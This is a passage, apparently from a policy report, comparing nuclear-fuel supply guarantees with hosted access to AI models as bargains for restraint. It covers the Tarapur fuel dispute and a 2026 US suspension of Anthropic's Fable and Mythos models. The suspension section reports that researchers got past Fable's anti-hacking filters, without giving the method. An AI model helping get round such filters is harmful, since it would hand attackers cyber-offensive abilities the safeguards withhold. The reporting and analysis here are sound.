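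Several considerations qualify this conclusion. Customers pay for hosted access, so the supplier loses income if it cuts them off, whereas a leader that pays a laggard saves money by stopping. Recipients also learn something from using the models, and could learn far more by distilling them. Both preserve the threat that recipients will build their own models, though distillation does so by undermining the restraint that access is meant to buy.

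Open-weight models have a similar effect without any help from the supplier. Whenever a developer publishes a better one, every laggard gets a better starting point for its own programme, whether or not it has signed an agreement. Laggards can still threaten to pursue their own programmes, but what the leader can offer them is worth less.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that hosted access is worth 100 a year to a state, an open-weight model 70, and a training programme of its own 80 after costs. The bargain forbids the programme but allows the open-weight model as a fallback. If the supplier cuts off access, the state gets 70 from the open-weight model but spends 50 on switching, which leaves it with 20 that year. Each year is considered separately, and a cut-off lasts the whole year.

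If *p* is the yearly chance of a cut-off, the expected value of the bargain is

100 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* = 100 − 80*p*.

The best alternative is the state's own programme, at 80. The bargain is at least as good when 100 − 80*p* ≥ 80, or when *p* is at most 25%.

If a better open-weight model raises the fallback to 85, the state gets 35 instead of 20 in a year with a cut-off, and the expected value of the bargain rises to 100 − 65*p*. But the open-weight model also replaces the state's own programme as the best alternative, so the bargain must now be worth at least 85. The highest acceptable chance of a cut-off therefore falls to 15/65, or about 23%.

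| Value of the open-weight fallback | Best alternative to the bargain | Value in a year with a cut-off | Highest acceptable yearly chance of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80 (own programme) | 20 | 25% |
| 80 | 80 (either) | 30 | about 29% |
| 85 | 85 (open-weight model) | 35 | about 23% |
| 95 | 95 (open-weight model) | 45 | about 9% |

A better fallback at first makes the bargain easier to accept, because it works as insurance. Above 80, it starts to compete with the bargain, and the limit falls quickly. A state with a fallback of 85 would not start a programme worth 80 even if it had promised nothing. The supplier would be giving access in return for restraint it would have had anyway, unless the state wanted a programme for military reasons or out of pride, which these values leave out.

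The limit also depends on how long a cut-off lasts. A state that has disbanded its training team can't rebuild it in a year, so it would lose more from a long cut-off than the example allows, and the true limit would be lower. It might lose far less from a suspension of a few weeks. The bargain would add nothing for the state, at any value of *p*, if companies would sell to it whether or not it signed, because it could then have the 100 at the same risk without promising anything.

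### Rival suppliers

A state's best alternative may also be another supplier. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues that competition between suppliers explains the spread of nuclear technology. Unless suppliers form a cartel, they compete harder for sales as their number grows, and buyers can play one off against another. In 1975, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology along with power reactors, despite American objections. The great powers try to prevent such transfers. Gheorghe argues that they are most likely to succeed when one of them dominates the world and least likely when there are several, and that intense rivalry among them makes success harder still.

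By that account, the outlook for an AI bargain is poor, because the United States and China are rivals and both have companies eager to export. Winter-Levy describes how Saudi Arabia, facing American limits on advanced chips, expanded its joint ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in another, Zhipu AI. American restrictions on satellite exports may also have helped foreign space industries grow. The Nuclear Suppliers Group eased this problem for reactors by getting the main exporters to agree on conditions. An equivalent for AI would need Chinese members and would have to cover companies that give their models away.

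Chatham House judges that siding with one AI superpower can be the most rational choice for a state that faces an acute security threat, has limited technical capacity or already has strong ties to that power. Such a state gets the most advanced technology without bearing the full cost of developing it. Because it has the weakest alternatives, a supplier could ask more of it in return, but the state probably wouldn't have built a frontier model anyway.

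### How far behind the open-weight models are

For a state that wants neither superpower as its supplier, the fallback is an open-weight model, and many of the best are Chinese. The research group Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many tests. From January 2026 to its measurement that spring, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

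A more recent measurement puts the leading open-weight model closer to closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days an open-weight model took to match a score that a closed model had reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, so a buyer who distrusted Chinese models would have had to accept a longer lag.

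Chinese models as a group, including closed ones, have trailed by more. Epoch AI found that they have lagged American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that they may slip to as much as nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

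The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train it on the questions by accident, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model will handle a ministry's own work. For cyber capabilities, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched what closed models could do six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was made by the company in which Saudi Arabia had invested, now called Z.ai.

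For much commercial work, a lag of this size may hardly matter. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, though it caused a stir in January 2025. Chinese open-weight models are also drastically cheaper to use, according to a report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to these cheaper models.

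Suppliers of hosted access have the most bargaining power where using a slightly older model is dangerous. A ministry that translates leaflets would give up very little for a model four months newer. A cyber-defence agency might give up a great deal, because an attacker with the newer model could find flaws that the agency's own model misses. But suppliers are most reluctant to share abilities like finding these flaws, which makes a bargain harder to reach.

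A lag measured in months can misrepresent the gap in ability if the pace of progress changes. In Epoch AI's figures, open-weight models are four months and 8 points behind the best closed models, which implies progress of about 2 points a month. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would grow to about 16 points. The best closed models would then be worth much more than the open-weight fallback.

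### Four scenarios from Carnegie

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, describes four scenarios based on whether progress is fast or slow and whether the "frontier premium" is large or small. The frontier premium is the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. The scenarios are called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

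In Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and the leading developers are far ahead. One company, or a small group, develops systems that others can't easily copy. Huge amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains, developers learn to block distillation and protect their methods, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The gap between American and Chinese models grows rapidly. The US government then has the means and the motive to restrict the best models, and public access to them shrinks, though allied governments may lobby for their own tier of access.

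A recipient would value hosted access most in Chokepoint World, since its fallback would be poor, but it would also have the least assurance of keeping that access. In Stafford and Trager's terms, the leader may be so far ahead that it doesn't need a deal. In the worked example, a recipient with a fallback of 40 would accept the bargain only if the yearly chance of a cut-off were about 18% or less, and that chance would probably rise in Chokepoint World.

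The bargain is better suited to a world with a large gap and slow progress, which the name Tiered Access seems to describe. The best models would still be worth having, but the recipient's threat to build its own would fade more slowly, and the supplier would be less afraid of sharing something decisive. The other two names suggest worlds with a small gap. Open-weight models would then be nearly as good as anything a supplier could offer, so hosted access would buy little restraint at any speed of progress. Countries would gain more from using cheap models than from negotiating for expensive ones.

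Nobody knows which of these worlds is coming, and one may turn into another. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, based partly on a workshop in June 2026, assumes that the American lead gives the United States only a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads. If so, an offer of access would secure more restraint now than later. In Chokepoint World, however, the value of access keeps rising, so an offer would secure more restraint later.

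Almost all of the Carnegie scenarios support the recommendation that a middle power find a link in the AI supply chain that others can't easily replace, such as ASML's chip-making machines in the Netherlands or TSMC's factories in Taiwan. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard's only way to punish a leader that breaks its promise is to race again. A state that controls a link in the supply chain can withhold something the leader needs, so its threat doesn't fade as its own research falls behind. The threat still may not last forever because, as Chicago Policy Review points out, the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the harder Washington will try to reproduce its work at home.

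## Cutting off supply: nuclear fuel in the 1970s and Claude models in 2026

A supplier's main threat is to end access it has granted. Its power to do so, called revocability, is greatest when the supplier hosts the model.

A peaceful-uses bargain relies on the threat to cut off supply to keep recipients from cheating. But the supplier could also cut off a state that has kept its word, which casts doubt on the third premise, the supplier's promise of continuity.

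A state has reason to comply only if cheating makes it more likely to lose access, so a supplier weakens its threat when it cuts off states that comply or keeps serving states that cheat. In the worked example above, a state that is cut off gets 20 that year instead of 100, a loss of 80. Suppose a state that cheats has an 80% chance of losing access and a state that complies has a 5% chance. Cheating then raises the risk by 75 percentage points, for an expected loss of 60. If quarrels and changes of policy raise the complying state's risk to 25%, the expected loss from cheating falls to 44. If the supplier also forgives most cheating, so that a state that cheats has only a 30% chance of losing access, the expected loss falls to 4.

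The bargain requires that a recipient lose the benefit if it breaks its promise. But suppliers also cut off access for other reasons, such as a shortage, a new law or fears about their own product, and a company may do so without a government order. In most of the cases below, the recipient had not broken any agreement with the supplier, or the two sides disagreed about whether it had.

### A shortage, an embargo and a new law

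In the early 1970s the United States enriched nearly all the uranium for reactors outside the communist countries. By mid-1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the enrichment plants, had promised all their capacity. That July it stopped taking new orders and told the buyers of fuel for 45 foreign reactors, two of them in Brazil, that their contracts were now conditional. Although the commission was not punishing anyone, those buyers could no longer count on their only large supplier.

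Canada, a major exporter of uranium, tightened its terms for all customers after India used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make plutonium for its 1974 test. The new terms included a say over whether buyers reprocessed fuel made from Canadian uranium. The European Community, Japan and Switzerland had not agreed by the end of 1976, so Canada stopped shipping uranium to them on 1 January 1977, although they had not misused it. Shipments resumed about a year later, after the buyers had made concessions that gave Canada stricter controls.

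The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 changed the terms of agreements already in force. States that did not count as nuclear powers under the NPT could now get American reactors and fuel only if they placed all their peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, even if their existing contracts required less. Existing customers had up to two years to comply. The president could waive the condition, but both houses of Congress could jointly overrule the waiver.

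In the same Act, Congress declared that the United States should confirm its reliability as a supplier to states with effective non-proliferation policies. But Congress had also changed the conditions of supply, which showed those states that a later Congress could change them again.

### The dispute over Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed to help India build a nuclear power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, and to supply its enriched uranium for 30 years. India accepted safeguards on this station but not on the rest of its nuclear programme. France had offered reactors without safeguards. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, India chose the American offer because it came with a favourable loan. The offer secured some restraint, but India could have had reactors without accepting safeguards, so the loan probably mattered more than the technology.

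The two reactors started commercial operation in October 1969. They needed enriched uranium, which India could not then make in useful quantities. A normal year's supply was about 20 tonnes.

India's 1974 test did not use plutonium from Tarapur, and the United States went on supplying the station for several years. The 1978 Act then required India to open all its peaceful facilities to inspection, and India refused. Its foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, defended the refusal in a parliamentary debate, arguing that a law passed in 1978 could not alter an agreement made in 1963 (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). American officials replied that Congress would not let them ship the fuel.

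In April 1978, ThePrint recounts, President Jimmy Carter overruled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, and ordered a fuel sale to go ahead. Even so, the Indian factory that makes Tarapur's fuel ran out of enriched uranium in mid-December 1978, according to the commission's papers, and the United States did not issue the next licence until March 1979.

India had placed two more orders, in September 1978 and August 1979. The United States held them back while it pressed for wider safeguards, then relented in May 1980 although India had conceded nothing. In the Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980), a State Department official said a major factor was the wish for closer ties with India during the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran. President Carter told Congress in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and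 Components to India* (1980) that he was authorising the export of spare parts and 39,718 kg of fuel.

Congress nearly stopped the sale, which it could block only if both chambers voted against it. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 against it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the affair, but the Senate approved it 48 to 46. One of the two shipments arrived, but Rao told parliament that the other never did.

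By late 1979 American officials had already worked out that France could take over the fuel supply, according to *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, a paper given at a historians' conference. This would avoid a conflict with American law and keep the Soviet Union from stepping in as supplier. Washington formally proposed the change in July 1982, with the 1963 agreement otherwise unchanged. India accepted, but France then asked that safeguards continue in some form after the agreement ended in 1993, a demand India had already rejected from the United States. France and India eventually settled, and the first French fuel arrived in May 1983.

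According to Business India (1993), an American embargo on spare parts had reduced each reactor's output from 210 to 160 megawatts. France stopped supplying fuel when the agreement expired in 1993. Some Indian officials quoted in Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) thought this was a ploy to make India sign the NPT. China and later Russia supplied the station's fuel instead.

Each side could accuse the other of breaking the agreement. India said the United States had imposed a new condition after the fact. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), a legal brief written for the American side, argues that India had already breached the agreement by claiming that from 1993 it could use the plutonium in Tarapur's spent fuel for any purpose, including weapons. According to the brief, this entitled the United States to suspend deliveries until India gave assurances. An AI bargain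 could run into the same trouble if the parties disagreed about, say, whether a training run counted as civilian research. If the supplier then cut off access to enforce the agreement, the recipient would see it as a betrayal.

The United States also had reason to fear the consequences of cutting off fuel. If it broke the 1963 agreement, India could argue that the safeguards on Tarapur no longer applied and could extract plutonium from the spent fuel there. Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told Congress that the 1980 sale would preserve some influence over Indian nuclear policy, according to a note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*. Ending hosted access to an AI model leaves no plutonium behind, but it does remove the recipient's reason to refrain from training models. A supplier can therefore punish a state this way only by giving up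 the restraint that access was meant to secure.

The cut-off failed to win wider restraint. India never accepted safeguards on its whole programme, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The narrower safeguards at Tarapur survived, partly because France supplied fuel instead.

### Whether cut-offs led states to enrich for themselves

In the 1982 debate, the opposition member Piloo Mody urged the Indian government to stop waiting for foreign fuel and arrange a supply at home. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all built enrichment plants after American supply became uncertain, and people who oppose cut-offs often cite these cases as a warning.

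Argentina fits the warning fairly well. In November 1983 it announced that it had learned to enrich uranium at a plant it had secretly built at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Work had begun in 1978, and officials said they had acted because the United States would no longer supply enriched uranium for research reactors. But Argentina had wanted independence from foreign suppliers well before then. In 1968 it chose a power reactor that runs on natural uranium, largely to avoid relying on foreign enrichment, and it was already experimenting with reprocessing.

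Brazil signed its agreement with West Germany in 1975, a year after its American fuel contracts became conditional. But Brazil had first tried to buy German centrifuges in the early 1950s, when the Western occupying powers in Germany held up the delivery. Its navy started a secret centrifuge programme in the late 1970s, partly because the enrichment method bought from West Germany worked poorly, the navy wanted fuel for submarines, and Argentina was a rival.

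The fuel cut-off cannot have been the original cause of South Africa's uranium enrichment program, because the program began first. The government announced in 1970 that it had its own enrichment method, and soon afterwards it started building the pilot plant that later produced material for its bombs. The United States began to withhold fuel for the country's Safari-1 research reactor only in the mid-1970s, and the 1978 Act later blocked fuel for the Koeberg power station. The cut-off may explain why the government also made fuel for Safari-1 and built a larger plant to supply Koeberg.

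All three countries were interested in enrichment before they lost American fuel. The cut-offs probably made their programmes larger or faster, and gave officials an argument for funding them. Looking only at countries that built enrichment plants also exaggerates the effect of the cut-offs, since Switzerland went through the Canadian embargo and never built one. In Western Europe, Urenco and the French-led group Eurodif were both founded before the American decision of 1974, though it did bring them customers.

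### June 2026, day by day

Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, can find unknown flaws in software and write code that exploits them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview version to about 50 organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, listed France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among the countries, and NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among the organisations. Also on 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an order that let companies volunteer new models for government vetting up to 30 days before release.

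The expansion had already caused friction. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company, and Anthropic quickly did. News reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

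On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to Glasswing partners.

On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's filters. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

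Officials said they spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that, on a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models but did not give details of the threat. The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model in the United States or abroad. Both models were offline everywhere by about 10 p.m.

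Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off Americans, which the government had not ordered, because the directive took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Foreign users may have benefited, since American customers also wanted the models back for the same reason. The law firm Greenberg Traurig has since advised businesses to work out which of their users are foreign nationals (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). If suppliers learn to sort users this way, a future government could cut off foreigners with much less disruption to Americans.

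Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks reached an impasse on Tuesday. The two sides resumed talks later that week, while allied leaders complained. Those affected included the European Union, which had been negotiating for weeks and lost its offer of Mythos within days of getting it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

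On Friday 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable stayed offline. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the letter granting this access, which also covered those institutions' foreign employees. A French engineer could therefore use the model at an approved American company but not at a French one.

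On Tuesday 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Glasswing's foreign partners waited longest, because Anthropic was still arranging with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 among them.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Officials feared that attackers could get past Fable's filters and use the underlying model's hacking abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. He said the government reluctantly turned to export controls after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reported that senior officials also called the controls a last resort.

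Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, so applying the same standard would stop nearly all frontier model releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

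Anthropic's later tests support its technical point. Several weaker models found the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable. Fable had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it had spent months warning that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, was not surprised that a government had believed a company that kept describing its product as a munition.

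To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research.

Whichever account is right, no foreign government caused the suspension. The dispute was between an American company and its own government, over a flaw that another American company had reported. Foreign users could not have prevented the suspension by keeping any promise.

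### Whether using a model counts as an export

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department does not have to publish such a letter or consult anyone first. Its lawyers cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. They also cited a department regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

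Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this was new. The department had never before treated access to a model as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology. A bill before Congress would have given it power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. A rule about military intelligence in particular countries also hardly explains a ban on every foreigner, including citizens of allies.

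Export law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests the government might cite distillation in response. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The essay argues that the mere possibility of distillation should not make access to Fable an export either.

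Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might sometimes qualify, for instance if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But a ban on all foreign use would still depend on showing that the filters didn't work. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the department, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict ordinary access at all.

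An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down, and the department lifted it a week later. A government can therefore interrupt access for weeks even when its legal authority is doubtful, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually comply before contesting the order.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 without receiving a directive. Two White House offices had asked it to offer the model at first only to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

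OpenAI agreed, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, it objected to making such a process permanent, arguing that the process keeps the best tools from users who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. General release followed on 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

No customer lost anything it already had, so a treaty that only barred suppliers from ending existing access would not have covered the delay. But because new models arrive every few months, a state that kept an old model and waited much longer than others for each new one would gradually lose most of the benefit it signed the treaty to get. A promise of continued access to AI would therefore have to include future models, whereas a reactor can use the same kind of fuel for decades.

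### Cut-offs by companies

Companies also end access on their own initiative. In July 2025, just after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner's email and other cloud services. The Russian company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara. Nayara said that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to do this, and it sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services within days.

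The services were office software, but Microsoft hosted them as a company would host an AI model. Microsoft, an American company, had stopped serving Nayara, an Indian one, because of an EU decision. A promise from the US government would have protected Nayara only if it also obliged American companies to keep serving customers when a third government objected.

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are majority-owned, directly or indirectly, from China or another country it does not serve. It had already excluded customers inside China, but Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad could still sign up. Anthropic argued that the Chinese government could compel such companies to share data or assist its intelligence services, and that the companies could distill Anthropic's models to build competing ones. Under this rule a Chinese-owned company in Singapore loses access regardless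 of how it has behaved.

Under Anthropic's rule, customers at least know in advance where they stand. Nayara had no such warning, but it could sue in a country where Microsoft does a lot of business. A small state with few customers would have less leverage over a supplier, which might decide that the revenue from serving it did not justify the legal risk.

### Months against hours

India received its last American fuel for Tarapur at about the end of 1980, and French fuel arrived in May 1983, but the station kept running throughout. In the October 1982 debate, a member of parliament cited a statement by the prime minister that the existing stock would last until 1984, and said that the station was working at 40% to 50% of its capacity. By running the reactors below capacity, India gained years to argue with Washington and find another supplier. By contrast, Anthropic's users lost Fable less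 than five hours after the directive arrived.

The loss was limited, despite the speed of the cutoff, because Fable had been public for only three days and few organisations can have depended on it. Anthropic's other models also stayed online, including the slightly weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Customers whose software switched automatically to the newest model may have had to reroute it. A much harder test would be to cut off every model from one supplier after a health ministry had built its records system around them, which nobody has done.

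Access can also return quickly. Fable was back in 19 days, whereas the Tarapur dispute lasted years. A supplier of hosted access could punish a minor breach by suspending a state for a day, while a one-day halt in fuel deliveries would not affect a loaded reactor. It could also slow the service or withdraw only one model. Such small penalties are more believable than a total cut-off because the supplier loses little by imposing them.

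But when a cut-off is easy to impose and reverse, officials need less of a reason to order one. A regulator, the president and both houses of Congress each had a say over a single fuel order for Tarapur, and the argument lasted many months. About a day after Amazon's warning, one department issued the directive that shut down Fable.

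## Guarantees of supply: from fuel banks to trusted partners

A supply assurance is meant to keep a buyer supplied if its supplier cuts it off for political reasons. It can have three layers. The first is a working market, where a buyer refused by one seller can go to another. The second is a set of backup promises, in which other suppliers commit in advance to step in. The third is a physical reserve of material for a buyer that nobody will serve.

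The market protects most buyers of reactor fuel well. Within two years, one Finnish power plant bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies, according to the IAEA expert group report *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005). Promises of backup supply cost little because nobody has to store anything, but the uranium stays in the countries that worried buyers trust least. Sponsors can put a reserve elsewhere, but someone has to pay for it, guard it and decide who may draw on it.

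### A decade of talks, 1977 to 1987

The cut-offs of the 1970s led governments to discuss all three layers. Experts in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (1977–1980) looked for a fuel cycle that would be harder to misuse for weapons, but concluded that none was inherently safer than the others. They regarded a competitive market as the best assurance of supply and described two backups for emergencies, a "safety net" of promises among suppliers and an international fuel bank. They also wanted governments to manage changes of policy so that disagreements did not interrupt deliveries. In February 1980, according to the IAEA Bulletin, the participants declared that they had found ways to make supply more certain while minimising the risk of proliferation.

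The IAEA then set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply to turn these ideas into an agreement. It met from 1980 to 1987 but could not agree on general principles for nuclear cooperation or on the emergency backups. Many states without nuclear power refused to settle the backups separately. Those states had no reactors to refuel, so a fuel bank alone would have given them little.

The IAEA expert group later concluded that this and similar efforts had failed mainly because states could not agree on what participants should have to promise about non-proliferation. States also felt less pressure to agree as nuclear plant construction slowed in much of the developed world.

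### The bargain proposed in 2005

Interest in supply guarantees revived after 2003, when Iran's secret enrichment plant came to light. ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, appointed the expert group in 2004, and its February 2005 report described three levels of guarantee. Enrichment companies could promise to serve a customer that another company had dropped. Governments could back those promises. The IAEA could itself be the guarantor, either by owning uranium or, more probably, by arranging for supplier countries to provide it.

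In return, recipients would agree not to build or run enrichment and reprocessing plants for at least the length of the supply contract. They would also accept the Additional Protocol, which helps inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activities. This was a full peaceful-uses bargain, exchanging a guaranteed benefit for a specific restraint.

The group also listed what buyers might demand before they relied on a guarantee:

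- Several different suppliers take part.
- Enough of them consent to the transfers in advance.
- A significant amount of the material is free of any country's veto.
- There is spare capacity for emergencies, like the oil stocks that members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, must hold.
- A credible, quick and non-discriminatory procedure governs releases.
- The emergency price is fair and close to the market price.
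- A neutral process determines whether the recipient has kept its non-proliferation commitments.

### Why importing states resisted

Governments, companies and international bodies put forward about a dozen schemes in these years, and several of the early ones required recipients to give up enrichment and reprocessing. In February 2004 US President George W. Bush proposed that exporters guarantee fuel to states that renounced both, and refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. A later American plan divided the world into "fuel cycle states" and "reactor states". The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, and a group of six supplier countries also asked recipients to forgo enrichment and reprocessing plants.

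Many importing states objected to these schemes. The NPT already separates states with nuclear weapons from states without them, and the schemes would have added a division between states that may make fuel and states that must buy it. Importers also suspected a cartel. Yudin (2010) pointed out in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that four firms then held about 97% of the international enrichment market, and a ban on newcomers would have protected them.

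In June 2009 the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, and China raised practical objections at the IAEA's Board of Governors. In a statement that Yudin reprints, they noted that enriched uranium must still be made into fuel assemblies before a reactor can use it. The assembly design usually belongs to the company that built the reactor, so a state with a sudden shortage could not use the uranium quickly. A supplier could also disguise a political cut-off as a technical or commercial problem, which the backup would not cover, or try to get the IAEA to block the uranium's release.

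The bloc also objected to excluding any state whose safeguards record the Board was discussing, because such discussions had sometimes followed mere allegations. Several Board members stopped two fuel bank proposals from going forward at that meeting.

By then the sponsors had largely stopped requiring states to give up enrichment. The World Nuclear Association dropped that requirement in March 2009, and by 2010 only the six-country scheme still had it. ElBaradei said that any mechanism that "smacks of inequality or dependency" would never get started. The IAEA's Board approved a Russian fuel reserve in November 2009 and the agency's own fuel bank in December 2010, and neither requires a state to give up enrichment.

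The sponsors got their reserves by dropping their demand for the restraint that the reserves were originally meant to secure. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the American non-profit that started the IAEA bank with a $50 million pledge, could only hope that the bank would give states "the confidence to decide against" building their own plants, as one of its vice-presidents put it in a press release. States may well decide that way, but they have not promised to.

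### The IAEA bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. The IAEA owns the uranium, and the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the Kazakh city of Oskemen stores it. Donors pledged $150 million, enough to set up the bank and run it until 2036, according to the IAEA.

The American investor Warren Buffett gave NTI its $50 million on condition that governments added $100 million. The US Congress provided $49.5 million. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates gave $10 million each and Norway $5 million, as AsiaNews (2015) reported. The European Union also contributed. Kazakhstan gave $400,000 and provided the site.

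The IAEA will release uranium to a member state only if all these conditions hold:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to a nuclear power plant.
- The state cannot get the uranium from the market, from another state or in any other way.
- The IAEA's latest annual safeguards report found no diversion of the state's declared nuclear material.
- The Board is not considering any safeguards issue concerning the state.
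- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material.

The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the Board informed. This means no supplier has a formal veto, which addresses one of the objections raised in 2009. But Board members could still obstruct a release indirectly by raising a safeguards issue about the applicant.

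The state pays the full cost of restocking the bank before the uranium leaves. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for power reactors, and may not enrich, reprocess or re-export it without the IAEA's consent. The uranium travels by train to a plant that can turn it into fuel, so the delay that the Group of 77 complained about remains. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA had to arrange transit through Russia and China.

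### The Russian and American reserves

Russia and the United States keep reserves of their own, which give the supplier's government more control.

| | IAEA bank | Angarsk reserve | American Assured Fuel Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 90 tonnes, in Kazakhstan | 120 tonnes, in Siberia | About 230 tonnes planned, in the United States |
| Who paid | Donors | Russia | United States, using surplus weapons uranium |
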